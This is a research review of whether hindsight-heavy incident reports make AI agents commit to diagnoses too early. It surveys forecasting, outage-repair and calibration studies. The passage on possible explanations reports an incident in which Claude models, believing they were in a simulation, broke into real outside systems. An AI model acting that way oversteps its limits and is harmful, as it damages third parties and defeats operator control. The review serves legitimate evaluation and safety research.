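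The versions should match in length, tense and number of facts. Dead ends take up space, so the tidy versions would need other material, such as descriptions of the system, to be as long. Otherwise doubt and length would change together, as they did in the 800 maths answers. The models also need the same later training. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) suggests that giving models from different periods the same instruction data may have blurred the differences between them, so researchers should test each model before and after this training.

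During each simulated outage, researchers would record which checks the agent made before its first risky action. They would also ask the agent at fixed points for the probability of each possible cause and calculate a Brier score from its answers. They would then add up the harm from wrong repairs and from delay, based on the actual state of the simulated system. The obvious cause should be wrong in a realistic share of outages, and that share should be the same for every model.

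The test would have to be much larger than a 30-question competition. If training on one version of the reports raised the share of outages with a harmful first action from 20% to 30%, researchers would need about 290 outages per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need several training runs for each version, because two runs on the same text can produce different models.

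The hardest confound is causal knowledge. A model learns from retrospective reports what causes outages, for example that an old version of the software may be unable to read new records. A model trained without them might check more because it has learned caution, or because it doesn't know what is wrong. Stating the cause somewhere in all four versions reduces this problem, and a separate quiz on causes would show whether any difference in knowledge remains. Counting checks alone can also rank a worse agent higher. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that runs the check, can't interpret the result and undoes the release anyway would average −3, compared with −2 for one that never checks.

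## How do AI models perform while a crisis is still unfolding?

Nobody has yet trained models on different accounts of the same outages, so the next best evidence comes from testing existing models on problems whose outcome they can't know. In a test on an unfolding war, several models estimated probabilities fairly well and were not overconfident on average. Agents do worse at finding and repairing faults in running systems, and they often settle on a cause too early. But none of these tests isolates the effect of training on hindsight-heavy accounts, and several other explanations fit the failures at least as well.

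### Forecasting a war from the day's news

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) used the start of this war to test five models whose training data ended before it. The researchers picked 11 moments between February 27 and March 6, such as the first Iranian strikes and Qatar's halt to gas production. For each moment, they gave the models up to about 120,000 words or pieces of words of news from 12 outlets, all of which was supposed to predate that moment. The models then gave probabilities for 42 checkable questions, such as whether Iran would retaliate. The researchers counted an event as having happened if it occurred by the time they wrote the paper, at least a week later.

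The paper's score is the average probability that a model gave to what actually happened, so a forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.5. The five models averaged 0.72, ranging from 0.63 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Gemini 3.1 Flash and Qwen 3.5. These scores are not the share of questions the models got right. The models did best on economic effects (0.79) and worst on political signals and on whether the war would spread (0.67 for each).

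This score rewards overconfidence. If a certain kind of event happens 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 70% averages 0.58, while one who always says 100% averages 0.70. But the paper gives each model's score on each question, which is enough to calculate better measures. The average Brier score is about 0.13, against 0.25 for always saying 50%. The models favoured the right answer about 82% of the time, and their confidence in the answer they favoured averaged 79% (81% when right and 72% when wrong). Of about 100 answers with at least 85% confidence, seven were wrong.

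The models were about as confident as they should have been on these questions. This is modest evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that models trained on retrospective accounts are overconfident about any new crisis. The evidence isn't stronger because the 42 questions were closely related, all being about one war, and many were easy. One asked whether attacks on an oil refinery and a tanker could make oil prices volatile. The study also didn't have human forecasters answer the same questions.

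The models also seem to have seen news from after the question dates. On a question set on February 28, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a 95% chance that Iran would retaliate for the strikes, but its answer described Iranian strikes on American bases as having already happened. It also named a new supreme leader, whose appointment the paper dates to March 3. News sites often update published articles, so the researchers may have collected later versions that still carried the original dates. If so, the news archive gave the models some hindsight, and their scores are somewhat too high.

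The models did worst on whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments. On average they put the chance at 82%, but Iran had not withdrawn by the cutoff. Li, Li and Zhou think some models assumed that a war this severe would quickly end such commitments. Four other questions had average scores below 0.4, including whether the United States could send ground troops.

### Did the models expect a repeat of 2025?

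Before the strikes, all the models predicted a fairly quick and clean resolution. GPT-5.4 rated a narrow nuclear deal mediated by Oman as the most likely outcome. As the war spread, the models generally raised their estimates of how long it would last.

| Period | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| February 27–28 | Ceasefire framework in 2–8 weeks | Decisive period of 2–4 weeks, political transition in 1–3 months |
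| March 1–3 | Pause from exhaustion in 3–8 weeks, first talks in 3–6 months | Heaviest fighting over in 4–8 weeks |
| March 6 | Formal framework in 6–12 weeks | Heavy pressure for 4–8 weeks, fighting over in 3–6 months |

The researchers read the answers and wrote these summaries themselves, so the table is only a rough record. It also doesn't show whether a model would give up a forecast it had committed to, because the researchers asked each question separately, without showing the model its earlier answers. During an outage, an agent would usually have its earlier diagnosis in its notes.

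The war was also a natural test of outcome anchoring. In June 2025, Israel and the United States had struck Iran in a twelve-day war, and Iran's response had been restrained. The news given to the models described this, so an anchored model would have predicted that the new fighting would stay limited too. Several models' answers rejected the comparison. Claude's included a warning about a "June 2025 Template" problem and the argument that Iran, having survived one American attack, no longer feared total war. Gemini's contained much the same argument.

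That is encouraging, but the models may not have worked it out on their own. Claude's answer on retaliation quoted an analyst from the supplied news who said the 2025 war had freed Iran from its fear of total war. A cleaner test would leave out such commentary and vary how the earlier war ended, as Fischhoff did with the war between the British and the Gurkhas.

### When reports are missing or conflict

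In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how models cope with incomplete information. They turned 136 conflicts since 1945 into anonymous battlefield scenarios and asked nine models to act as commander. Three AI judges scored each plan from 0 to 1 against a checklist covering targets, forces, timing and the safety of the model's own troops. The researchers then removed some sentences from each scenario, or replaced details with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources.

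| Information given to Claude Opus 4.6 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.84 |
| 20% missing | 0.82 |
| 40% missing | 0.74 |
| 60% missing | 0.52 |
| 40% replaced with conflicting reports | 0.48 |

The way the models failed matters more here than their lower scores, since human commanders would presumably do worse with less information too. With more than 40% of the information missing, the models did not generally become more cautious or ask for clarification. When the terrain and civilian locations were missing but troop numbers remained, they often just compared the numbers. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the others. An agent in the payment outage would be doing the same if it found evidence in one log that the release caused the outage and in another that the bank did, then ignored the second log.

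But *WARBENCH* gave models little reason to ask for more information before planning. They had orders to draft a plan, and the checklist had no points for questions, so asking first would probably have lowered a model's score. The models also received each scenario all at once, so the test shows how they handle missing information but not how they respond as new reports arrive.

Models' behaviour can also change over the course of a crisis. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 multi-turn crisis simulations in which older models such as GPT-4o acted as nations. The models' average score on the study's scale of tolerance for civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the later ones. This could be because the simulated crises worsened as much as because the models' judgment changed.

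### Do models revise enough?

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested revision more directly. They collected 1,613 Metaculus questions, each paired with a news item that might have changed people's minds. Six models rated how likely the event was, with and without the news. The researchers compared each model's change with the change in Metaculus's combined human forecast over the same period. Judging the models against the human forecast instead of the final outcome avoids outcome bias.

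The models revised too little. Even the best one matched the direction of the human change (up, down or none) in only 35% of cases. All six models' forecasts were also further from the human forecast with the news than without it. The models did better when asked only for the direction, and the best reached 49%, so part of the difficulty is turning a judgment into a number.

The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to current leading ones. They also had to answer on a ten-point scale, so they couldn't express small changes, while the human forecast could move by a single percentage point. The one news item chosen for each pair may not have been what changed people's minds. But if larger models also revise too little, they could keep a wrong diagnosis even when their first estimate was well calibrated.

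### Finding the fault in a running system

The clearest signs of premature commitment come from tests on simulated outages. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) created 90 failures in live test systems, along with harmless disturbances such as a program that crashes and restarts by itself. It tested agents running on models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the agent and model, they made the right diagnosis in 38.1 to 72.6% of cases and a successful repair in 40.4 to 78.5%.

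Agents often treated the first plausible anomaly they found as the failure they had to explain. Some found evidence of the real cause and disregarded it. Agents tended to recover when they checked their conclusions. When there were several faults at once, they often explained only part of the problem. One scenario combined a fault in a monitoring program, which customers would never notice, with a wrong network setting that made customers' requests fail. An agent that stopped after finding the monitoring fault would leave customers without service.

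*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) examined where models' reasoning goes wrong. The researchers gave six open-weight models the alerts from a simulated failure and a description of how the system's parts depend on one another, then asked them to name the faulty part and the type of fault. With three guesses allowed, the best results were 36% on the simpler system and 9% on the larger one.

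The researchers then had GPT-5 label errors in 3,073 of the models' reasoning records. Two of the labels correspond closely to premature commitment. "Anchoring bias" meant fixing on one explanation early and neglecting the others, and "failure to update belief" meant keeping a claim that later evidence contradicted. Runs with either error were at least 15 percentage points less likely to be correct than runs without it, and at most 55% as likely. This doesn't prove that early commitment caused the wrong answers, since a difficult fault could lead to both.

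Some models also skipped checks. In one setup, the smallest Qwen model used its tools to explore the connections between the system's parts in only 23% of runs, while most models did so in about 95% on average. Without that information, its account of how the fault had spread was a guess, and usually wrong.

*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could identify the cause of an incident from a report, and they often made one up. In one case, file uploads failed because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. The model's answer was a vague "backend service, API, or database" issue. Automatic scoring still rated this answer highly because it shared phrases such as "file upload" with the correct one. Training on such a score would reward models for sounding like an incident report, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

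Agents can also be too slow to act. In Tian, Bai and colleagues' *SRE-Marathon* (2026), about 60 faults began over an hour, with about six active at any time. Each lasted four to twelve minutes. The agent got a turn every two minutes and had 110 seconds to work in each. For each fault, linking the alerts to an incident, finding the cause and repairing the fault before it ended each counted for a third of the score. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often completed the first two steps but almost never repaired a fault in time.

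In *AI Agents for Incident Response*, Budichenko describes, from an engineer's point of view, how agents give confident but wrong explanations and get stuck investigating unimportant alerts. Training on hindsight-heavy accounts might explain the first failure, but it doesn't obviously explain the second. Without results from human engineers on the same faults, it is also hard to know how much worse the agents perform.

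### More checks than doctors

Medicine offers a comparison between models and doctors. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult published cases into staged exercises. A doctor or model started with a short summary and had to ask for each further detail or test. Practising doctors, who had to work without reference books or colleagues, diagnosed about 20% of their cases correctly. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, diagnosed about 79% correctly.

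The model also ordered more tests than the doctors, at about 2.6 times the cost, which is the opposite of what we would expect if hindsight-heavy training impaired it. The researchers then built a scaffold in which o3 played several roles, including one that challenged the leading diagnosis. With the scaffold, o3's accuracy was about the same, at 80%, and its tests cost 20% less than the doctors'.

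These patients did not get sicker while the model waited for results, so extra checks cost money but did no other harm, unlike in the payment outage. The cases were also teaching examples chosen for being unusual, so a model that always favored rare diagnoses would do better on them than in an ordinary clinic. Still, a model that had probably been trained on many case reports with known diagnoses investigated readily when the exercise allowed it.

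### What else could explain the failures?

One explanation is pressure to give an answer. Riddell and colleagues required three possible causes even when a model had evidence for only one, and found that models often added weakly supported causes to fill the list. *WARBENCH* required models to produce a battle plan. An agent that is only following such an instruction may appear to have ignored its own doubts.

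Models may also lose track of what matters in long or noisy records. When Yuan and colleagues gave models every news item so far instead of just the latest, the two larger models became worse at matching the direction of the human change. Riddell and colleagues found that accuracy often rose when they removed the records of calls between services. The models had focused on those records and neglected other evidence, which looks a lot like anchoring. But the models in the war study received far more text and still gave reasonable probabilities, so length alone can't explain these results.

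A model that has only an incident report can't query the system, so it has to guess. If it invents a cause, that is little evidence of whether it would skip a check when it had the right tools. Time also matters. Agents repaired up to 78.5% of the failures in *SREGym*, where there was usually one main failure to solve, but they repaired almost none in time in *SRE-Marathon*, which had overlapping faults and short turns. The two tests differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that working conditions can greatly affect results without any change in the models' training data.

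Finally, an agent may mistake a real emergency for an exercise. In September 2026, Anthropic described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It had told Claude models that they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. An agent that repairs a real payment database as if it were a test copy may seem overconfident about what caused the failure when it has actually misjudged how much harm its repairs could do.

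Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time in the same simulated outage.

| Possible cause of haste | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to answer | Let the agent hand over to a human without losing points | It makes fewer risky repairs |
| Long or noisy records | Present the same facts in much less text | It drops a wrong diagnosis sooner |
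| Missing tools | Add a query that would identify the cause | It runs the query before acting |
| Lack of time | Pause the outage while the agent works | It checks more before acting |
| Belief that the outage is an exercise | Add clear evidence that the system is real | It avoids actions it can't undo |
| Hindsight in training | Train a copy on accounts that keep the dead ends | It checks more when a check is worthwhile |

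Several of these could be true at once. For example, an agent might have learned from tidy reports to skip checks, but skip them only under time pressure. Pausing the outage would then hide the effect of training. So the researchers should also test the two trained copies with and without a time limit, to see whether the difference between the copies changes.

An easier approach is to test existing models, for example by checking whether the style of a record affects what an agent does. Researchers could give an agent the same logs twice, once as a live feed and once under the heading "post-incident review", without stating the cause in either. If the agent checked less under the second heading, it would have learned to treat retrospective writing as settled. That would support part of the concern about hindsight-heavy training, but it would also suggest that the agent is more cautious with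 live logs.

Another sign is which causes an agent blames when it has little evidence. Tian and colleagues cite a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs accounted for 39.5% of serious incidents. If an agent blamed such bugs in 80% of outages with a similar mix of causes, before reading any logs, it would be overestimating how often they are the cause. Selective reporting could produce this error as easily as hindsight, so researchers would also need to compare the agent's guesses with the causes named in published reports.

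If models struggle partly because little text is written while a crisis is unfolding, they should also do worse in private software outages than in wars, which newspapers cover daily. The results so far fit that pattern, but models estimated probabilities in the war study and mostly had to diagnose or repair faults in the outage tests. A fairer comparison would include both kinds of task in each kind of crisis, with the same penalties for delay and harmful actions.

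## Does skill with uncertainty from other domains carry over?

An agent's habits in an outage may come partly from text about other subjects. Language models also learn from weather forecasts, doctors' lists of possible diagnoses, forum threads where programmers rule out causes one by one, commentary on poker hands, and scientific papers with margins of error. Much of this text shows people reasoning before they know the answer. If a model learns a general skill with uncertainty from it, a few thousand incident reports written in hindsight may have little effect, especially if later training rewards the model for finding things out.

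The best evidence for this argument comes from forecasting, where AI systems now roughly match professionals on questions about future events. It is less clear that this skill carries over to an agent that has to act.

### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus runs a regular contest called FutureEval, in which AI forecasting programs, or bots, answer questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots. It then compares the professionals' pooled forecast with that of the ten best bots. For yes-or-no questions, the pooled forecast is the median probability, and the bots' score is

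$$100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability the team gave to what actually happened. Zero is a tie. If the professionals gave 61% to the actual outcome and the bots gave 50%, the bots lose about 20 points on that question.

| Round | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
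| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the latest results, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals led the bots by 0.26 points. This is a statistical tie (p = 0.935), though the true gap could be several points in either direction. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

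This score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A team that gives 1% to something that happens, when its opponents gave 50%, loses 391 points, which lowers its average over 99 questions by almost 4. So the pooled bots can't have made many more such mistakes than the professionals. A single bot might have, because one extreme forecast has little effect on the median.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. In August 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that enters an AI system in the contest. The next month, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won the Cup for the first time.

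A third contest, ForecastBench, is harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that the best systems had probably caught up with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding forecasting record. But ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for some questions, and a forecaster can do well by staying close to it. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than the price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. An agent working out why a shop's payments are failing has no market price to consult, so FutureEval is the more relevant test.

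### How much comes from search and pooling?

These bots are models with elaborate scaffolds. The developer of GreeneiBot2, which won the spring round, says it runs several news and web searches in parallel and combines repeated forecasts. Metaculus repeats this description but doesn't present it as the reason the bot won.

Metaculus also enters simpler bots of its own, which give different models the same prompt and usually a single news service. In the spring, for the first time, none of them reached the top ten, and only one made the top twenty. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus bot using Claude 4.5 Sonnet and a news search ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in that season's Cup, while the company de Neufville works with came third. The more elaborate bots may also have used newer models, so scaffolding may not explain the whole difference. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*,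 Alexander (2026) puts general-purpose models about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

Pooling bots into teams helps up to a point. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

An outage agent could also run several diagnoses and pool them, but pooling works less well for actions than for probabilities. Averaging forecasts of 40% and 80% gives a sensible 60%, but there is no repair halfway between undoing the release and editing the database.

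Some of the bots' caution also comes from their instructions. In the prompt for its own bots, Metaculus asks for one scenario leading to "yes" and another leading to "no", and recommends giving extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for most forecasting questions, but in an emergency something has just changed, so the agent would need different advice.

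### Training on questions with known answers

Developers can train this skill directly. They take a question whose answer is now known, give the model only information from before the answer, and ask for a probability. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used this method on a 14-billion-parameter model, with the reward

$$R=-(p-y)^2$$

which is the Brier score for one question with a minus sign ($p$ is the model's probability and $y$ the result). If the event's true chance is $q$, the expected penalty is

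$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The model can't change the last term, so it does best by making $p$ equal to $q$. A sound forecast can still score badly on a single question, much as Baron and Hershey's students marked down the physician whose patient died. Over thousands of questions, the luck largely averages out.

Forecast training uses the outcome only to score the forecast. The model has to give a probability without seeing the outcome, so it can be rewarded for doubt that was justified at the time. An incident report, by contrast, puts the outcome into the text that the model learns to predict, and in the self-distillation experiments the teacher had the solution while scoring each word.

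According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), one 14-billion-parameter model trained with such rewards matched the reported accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated. Another team trained a model on tens of thousands of questions generated from news stories and tested its calibration on unfamiliar kinds of question. But nobody had tested whether that model's skill carried over to expert tournaments.

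The choice of reward matters a great deal. Much of the later training of reasoning models uses maths or code problems and rewards only a correct final answer. This reward penalises a confident error no more than a cautious one, so calibration can get worse while accuracy improves, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains.

Using the Brier score alone fails in a different way when the model chooses its own answer and then rates its confidence in it. A model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence gets a perfect score. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way became almost perfectly calibrated but got virtually no questions right.

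*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) avoids the problem by combining the two rewards. With $c$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model earns $c-(p-c)^2$. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right and the model reports $q$ honestly, it expects to earn

$$q-q(1-q)=q^2$$

so a more accurate answer always pays more. With this combined reward, the same 3-billion-parameter model answered 63% of medium-difficulty questions correctly, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 4 percentage points. On hard questions it got 42% right and the gap was 9 points.

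Forecast training can also teach overconfidence if the model remembers the answers. The simulated-ignorance study found that models can't reliably ignore such memories. A model that remembers how its training questions ended gets the highest reward by predicting 0% or 100%, and it could become just as certain on questions whose outcomes it doesn't know. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes a system that avoids this by asking about unresolved events and rewarding the model once the outcomes are known.

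### Where calibration breaks down

Good calibration in one subject doesn't guarantee it in another. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on science questions. GPT-4o got 95% of high-school biology questions right, and its confidence was off by about 3 points. In expert-level chemistry, it was nearly as confident but got only 35% right, and its confidence was off by 48.5 points. Asking for its confidence separately from its answers cut the chemistry gap to 16 points.

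Xu and colleagues also found that models reported more confidence when playing an expert than when playing a layman, though their accuracy was similar. A scaffold that tells an agent it is an expert engineer might make it sound more confident without making it better at finding faults. Newer models are much better forecasters, but their skill still varies by subject. In the war study, models scored higher on economic effects than on political signals.

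Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, found a persistent inconsistency in 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For 60 everyday situations, such as someone taking an exam, they asked each model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. Their score is

$$\text{Skew}=P(\text{success})-\big(100-P(\text{failure})\big)$$

Cho and Koshiyama describe positive scores as optimism and negative scores as pessimism. Fourteen models had positive scores, from 4.2 to 16.6 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7.

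But the formula doesn't measure optimism, because it is the sum of the two probabilities minus 100, and swapping success and failure leaves it unchanged. A model that gives success 70% and failure 15% scores −15, although it expects success. A positive score means that the model tends to overstate the probability of whichever outcome the question names. In an outage, such a model would overestimate the probability that the release is to blame if asked about the release, and would do the same for the database if asked about that. An agent that asked itself only about the release could therefore become overconfident even if incident reports had no influence on it.

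When the question stated the true rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, the inconsistency disappeared. So giving an agent the company's record of what causes its outages might help. Telling GPT-5.4 to correct for optimism helped less, lowering its average estimate by 3.6 points, about a third of its score of 10.

Cho and Koshiyama also compared models before and after their later training, which matters for the claim that habits from pretraining survive it. Qwen3-14B's score went from +16.1 to −0.1, and Llama-3.2-3B's went from −6.4 to +18.7. Later training can evidently remove or create a distortion of this size.

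Even skilled forecasters may do badly in a field that is changing quickly. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters keep underestimating progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, that year. One such miss doesn't prove bad calibration, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Some experts also doubt that there is a general problem. But a new kind of emergency could also break patterns that held until then.

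### A forecaster does not have to act

In a forecasting contest, someone else decides what to ask, but an agent in the payment outage has to think of the possible causes itself. If it divides its probability carefully between the release and the database but never considers the bank, good calibration on past questions won't help much.

The agent also has to predict the effects of its own actions. A contest question might be whether payments will recover by noon, but the agent needs to know how likely they are to recover *if* it undoes the release. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions like this about a year earlier and found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, but expected it to improve gradually.

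Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead the agent. Suppose payments recovered 90% of the time after engineers undid a release, because they mostly undid releases they already had good reason to suspect. A forecaster could correctly give a 90% chance of recovery when an engineer chooses to undo a release. The chance could be much lower for an agent that undoes one without those reasons. Researchers at the institute are studying this with a computer strategy game, which they can replay from a saved position with one thing changed. Simulated outages would allow the same test.

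A forecaster can wait for more news without causing harm, but an agent in an outage cannot. Acting too early can also be harmful because it may destroy evidence, for example if restarting the database clears the logs that would have identified the fault.

Outages also make calibration at very high confidence unusually important. With the payoffs used earlier, acting without a check made sense only when the agent was more than about 97% sure. If an agent is 70% confident in diagnoses that are right 60% of the time, it will still check, so its error does no harm. If it is 98% confident in diagnoses that are right 90% of the time, it skips the check and gets an average payoff of 7 instead of 9. It takes about 80 forecasts made at 97% confidence to distinguish 97% accuracy from 90% accuracy. A contest with 99 questions of all kinds is unlikely to contain that many forecasts at this confidence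 level, so a company would have to test its agent's near-certain diagnoses separately.

### Do choices follow stated probabilities?

An agent with accurate probabilities still has to use them when it makes decisions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether models' choices were consistent with a single degree of belief. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts, giving a probability in some and making a decision in others. The stakes of the decisions were given as a probability threshold, as how much worse one error was than the other, or as the odds of a bet.

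The researchers used some of a model's answers to infer one number for its belief about the case, then used that number to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order 80 to 95% of the time. They stayed accurate when the researchers fitted their equations on two domains and tested them on the third. Weaker models were much less consistent.

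This is the best evidence that the link between belief and choice carries across domains, at least for strong models. Deciding whether to order a kidney test also involves deciding whether to check something. But a model's choices can be consistent with a belief that is wrong, and these models answered isolated questions, with no logs to read or repairs to carry out.

Smaller studies of games and simple simulated worlds found a looser connection. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tested open models in games with hidden information and reports that their stated beliefs were only somewhat closer to the correct ones than an even spread across the possibilities would have been. The Qwen and Mistral models acted on their stated beliefs somewhat more often than chance would predict, but the OLMo model did not. The researchers asked for beliefs and actions in separate prompts, so the change of wording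 may explain part of the mismatch. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed agents' reasoning as they moved around grids described in text. The agents reported less uncertainty as they neared a decision, but individual changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in the action they preferred.

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, found a sharper split between the probabilities that 12 leading models stated and their decisions to answer. The models received questions that nobody can reliably answer, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. They could give a probability, search the web or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Models gave an answer 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question and 54% of the time when it came with a professional-looking panel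 of market indicators, although the probabilities they stated barely changed. Invented numbers had about the same effect as real ones in a separate comparison, where models answered 36.8% of the time with invented numbers, 37.6% with real ones and 24.5% with no panel.

The 54% figure overstates how reckless the models were, because giving a probability of 52% counted as committing to an answer. Only 7.5% of responses to the full panel were at least 15 points away from 50%. "52%" is a reasonable reply to a client asking about shares, but an agent repairing a database has to either make the repair or hold off, and a repair made at 52% confidence changes the records as much as one made at 98%. If irrelevant graphs on a dashboard make an agent more willing to act, accurate probabilities won't prevent the damage.

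The models also differed widely. Three of the twelve were strongly affected by the panel, four never answered after seeing it, and three answered with or without it. An extra step made a large difference. When Aggarwal asked the models to judge first whether the question was answerable, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time and then answered only 0.4% of those questions. An outage agent's scaffold could similarly require it to state whether the evidence so far is enough to identify the cause before offering it any repairs.

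Aggarwal also showed that restraint can transfer between subjects. After he trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers, it declined all the original share-price questions and showed restraint on cryptocurrency, sport and weather too. In those tests, the word "will" appeared in every unanswerable question and no answerable ones, so the model could have learned to decline questions containing that word. But on another set, where answerable questions also used the future tense, it wrongly declined only 2 of 72.

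When the response format left no room for reasoning, the model no longer reliably declined to answer, and in one run of a variant of the training it answered all 48 unanswerable questions. A scaffold that accepts only a repair command could have the same effect on an outage agent, even one that shows good judgment when it can write out its reasoning.

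## Does live information at deployment make up for hindsight in training?

An agent in the payment outage can learn about the present situation from the shop's logs, the bank's status page, the engineers' messages and the company's repair guides, instead of relying on memory. This is the second counterargument to the worry about crisis accounts, and it is a good one on questions of fact. If the logs show that the payment records are undamaged, it hardly matters how many damaged databases appeared in the agent's training data.

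But something has to determine which logs the agent reads and when it stops reading. If the agent decides, habits from training can still affect the outcome. The scaffold can handle some of those decisions, but it can also introduce hindsight by supplying old cases along with their endings.

### What an agent at Google receives

Google has published a detailed account of such a scaffold. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, describe how several AI systems handle faults in the company's services. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running.) These four do most of the work after an alert:

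| System | What it receives | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alert | The alert, monitoring data, logs, recent software changes, similar past incidents | Add facts and possible causes to the alert, usually within about two minutes, but change nothing |
| Incident Hypothesis | AI Alert's findings, repair guides, patterns from past incidents | Suggest one likely cause and ways to verify it |
| AI Operator | The alert, repair guides, examples of how experts investigated similar incidents | Run several investigations at once, then choose a repair |
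| Actuation Agent | The repair that AI Operator chose | Check the repair, then carry it out or ask a human |

The Actuation Agent starts with a dry run, which predicts what a repair would do without changing anything. It also confirms that the repair relates to an open incident and checks for other repairs in progress. A human must approve critical operations. In minor incidents, the repair can go ahead without approval unless the agent finds the risk unusually high.

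AI Operator then waits to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it doesn't. If it can't find the cause, or the problem falls outside its limits, it hands the incident and a record of its investigation to an engineer. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses everything the agents are doing.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues want live data to ground the models in the current state of Google's systems as well as in their training. But Google also trains its models further on common failure patterns, so the agents receive information about past incidents through both live data and training.

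In a controlled comparison, Incident Hypothesis cut the average time engineers took to contain an incident by 10%. Papapanagiotou and colleagues credit another tool, which gathers the evidence for each incident on one screen, with cutting that time by about 44% in the incidents it supports, but they don't describe a controlled comparison for this figure. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but the paper gives no success rate for it. The measured gains therefore come from giving human engineers better information, which is weaker evidence about a model that makes the decision itself.

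### What emergency call centres want

Carey's *Survey* (2026) reports that 740 emergency communications professionals said AI should begin with routine tasks such as transcribing calls, handling non-emergency calls and translating. They broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers. Carey also reports that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) apparently covers the same survey, and its higher figure presumably reflects a wider category. It attributes the research to APCO International, a professional association, and RapidSOS, a company that sells technology to 911 centres.

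Hindsight from training can do little harm when an AI only transcribes or translates what a caller said, because a person decides how to respond. It can do more harm when an AI handles non-emergency calls. Someone who calls about indigestion may be having a heart attack, and the AI has to recognize the emergency before anyone knows the outcome.

### Correcting a belief and correcting a habit

Suppose tidy reports have left the agent 98% sure that the release caused the payment failures, when 60% would be right. A test then points to the database. Such tests point to the true cause 95% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the odds on the release fall by a factor of 19, from 49 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1. The agent should now be 72% sure that the release is to blame, whereas an agent that had started at 60% should be only 7% sure.

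A second, independent test with the same result would bring the first agent's estimate to 12%. Live data can therefore overcome a distorted starting belief, although it takes more data to do so.

This assumes that the results arrive whether or not the agent asks for them. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that is 98% sure won't run even a perfect test, so it won't get the result that could correct its belief. An agent that has merely copied the habit of skipping checks won't run the test either.

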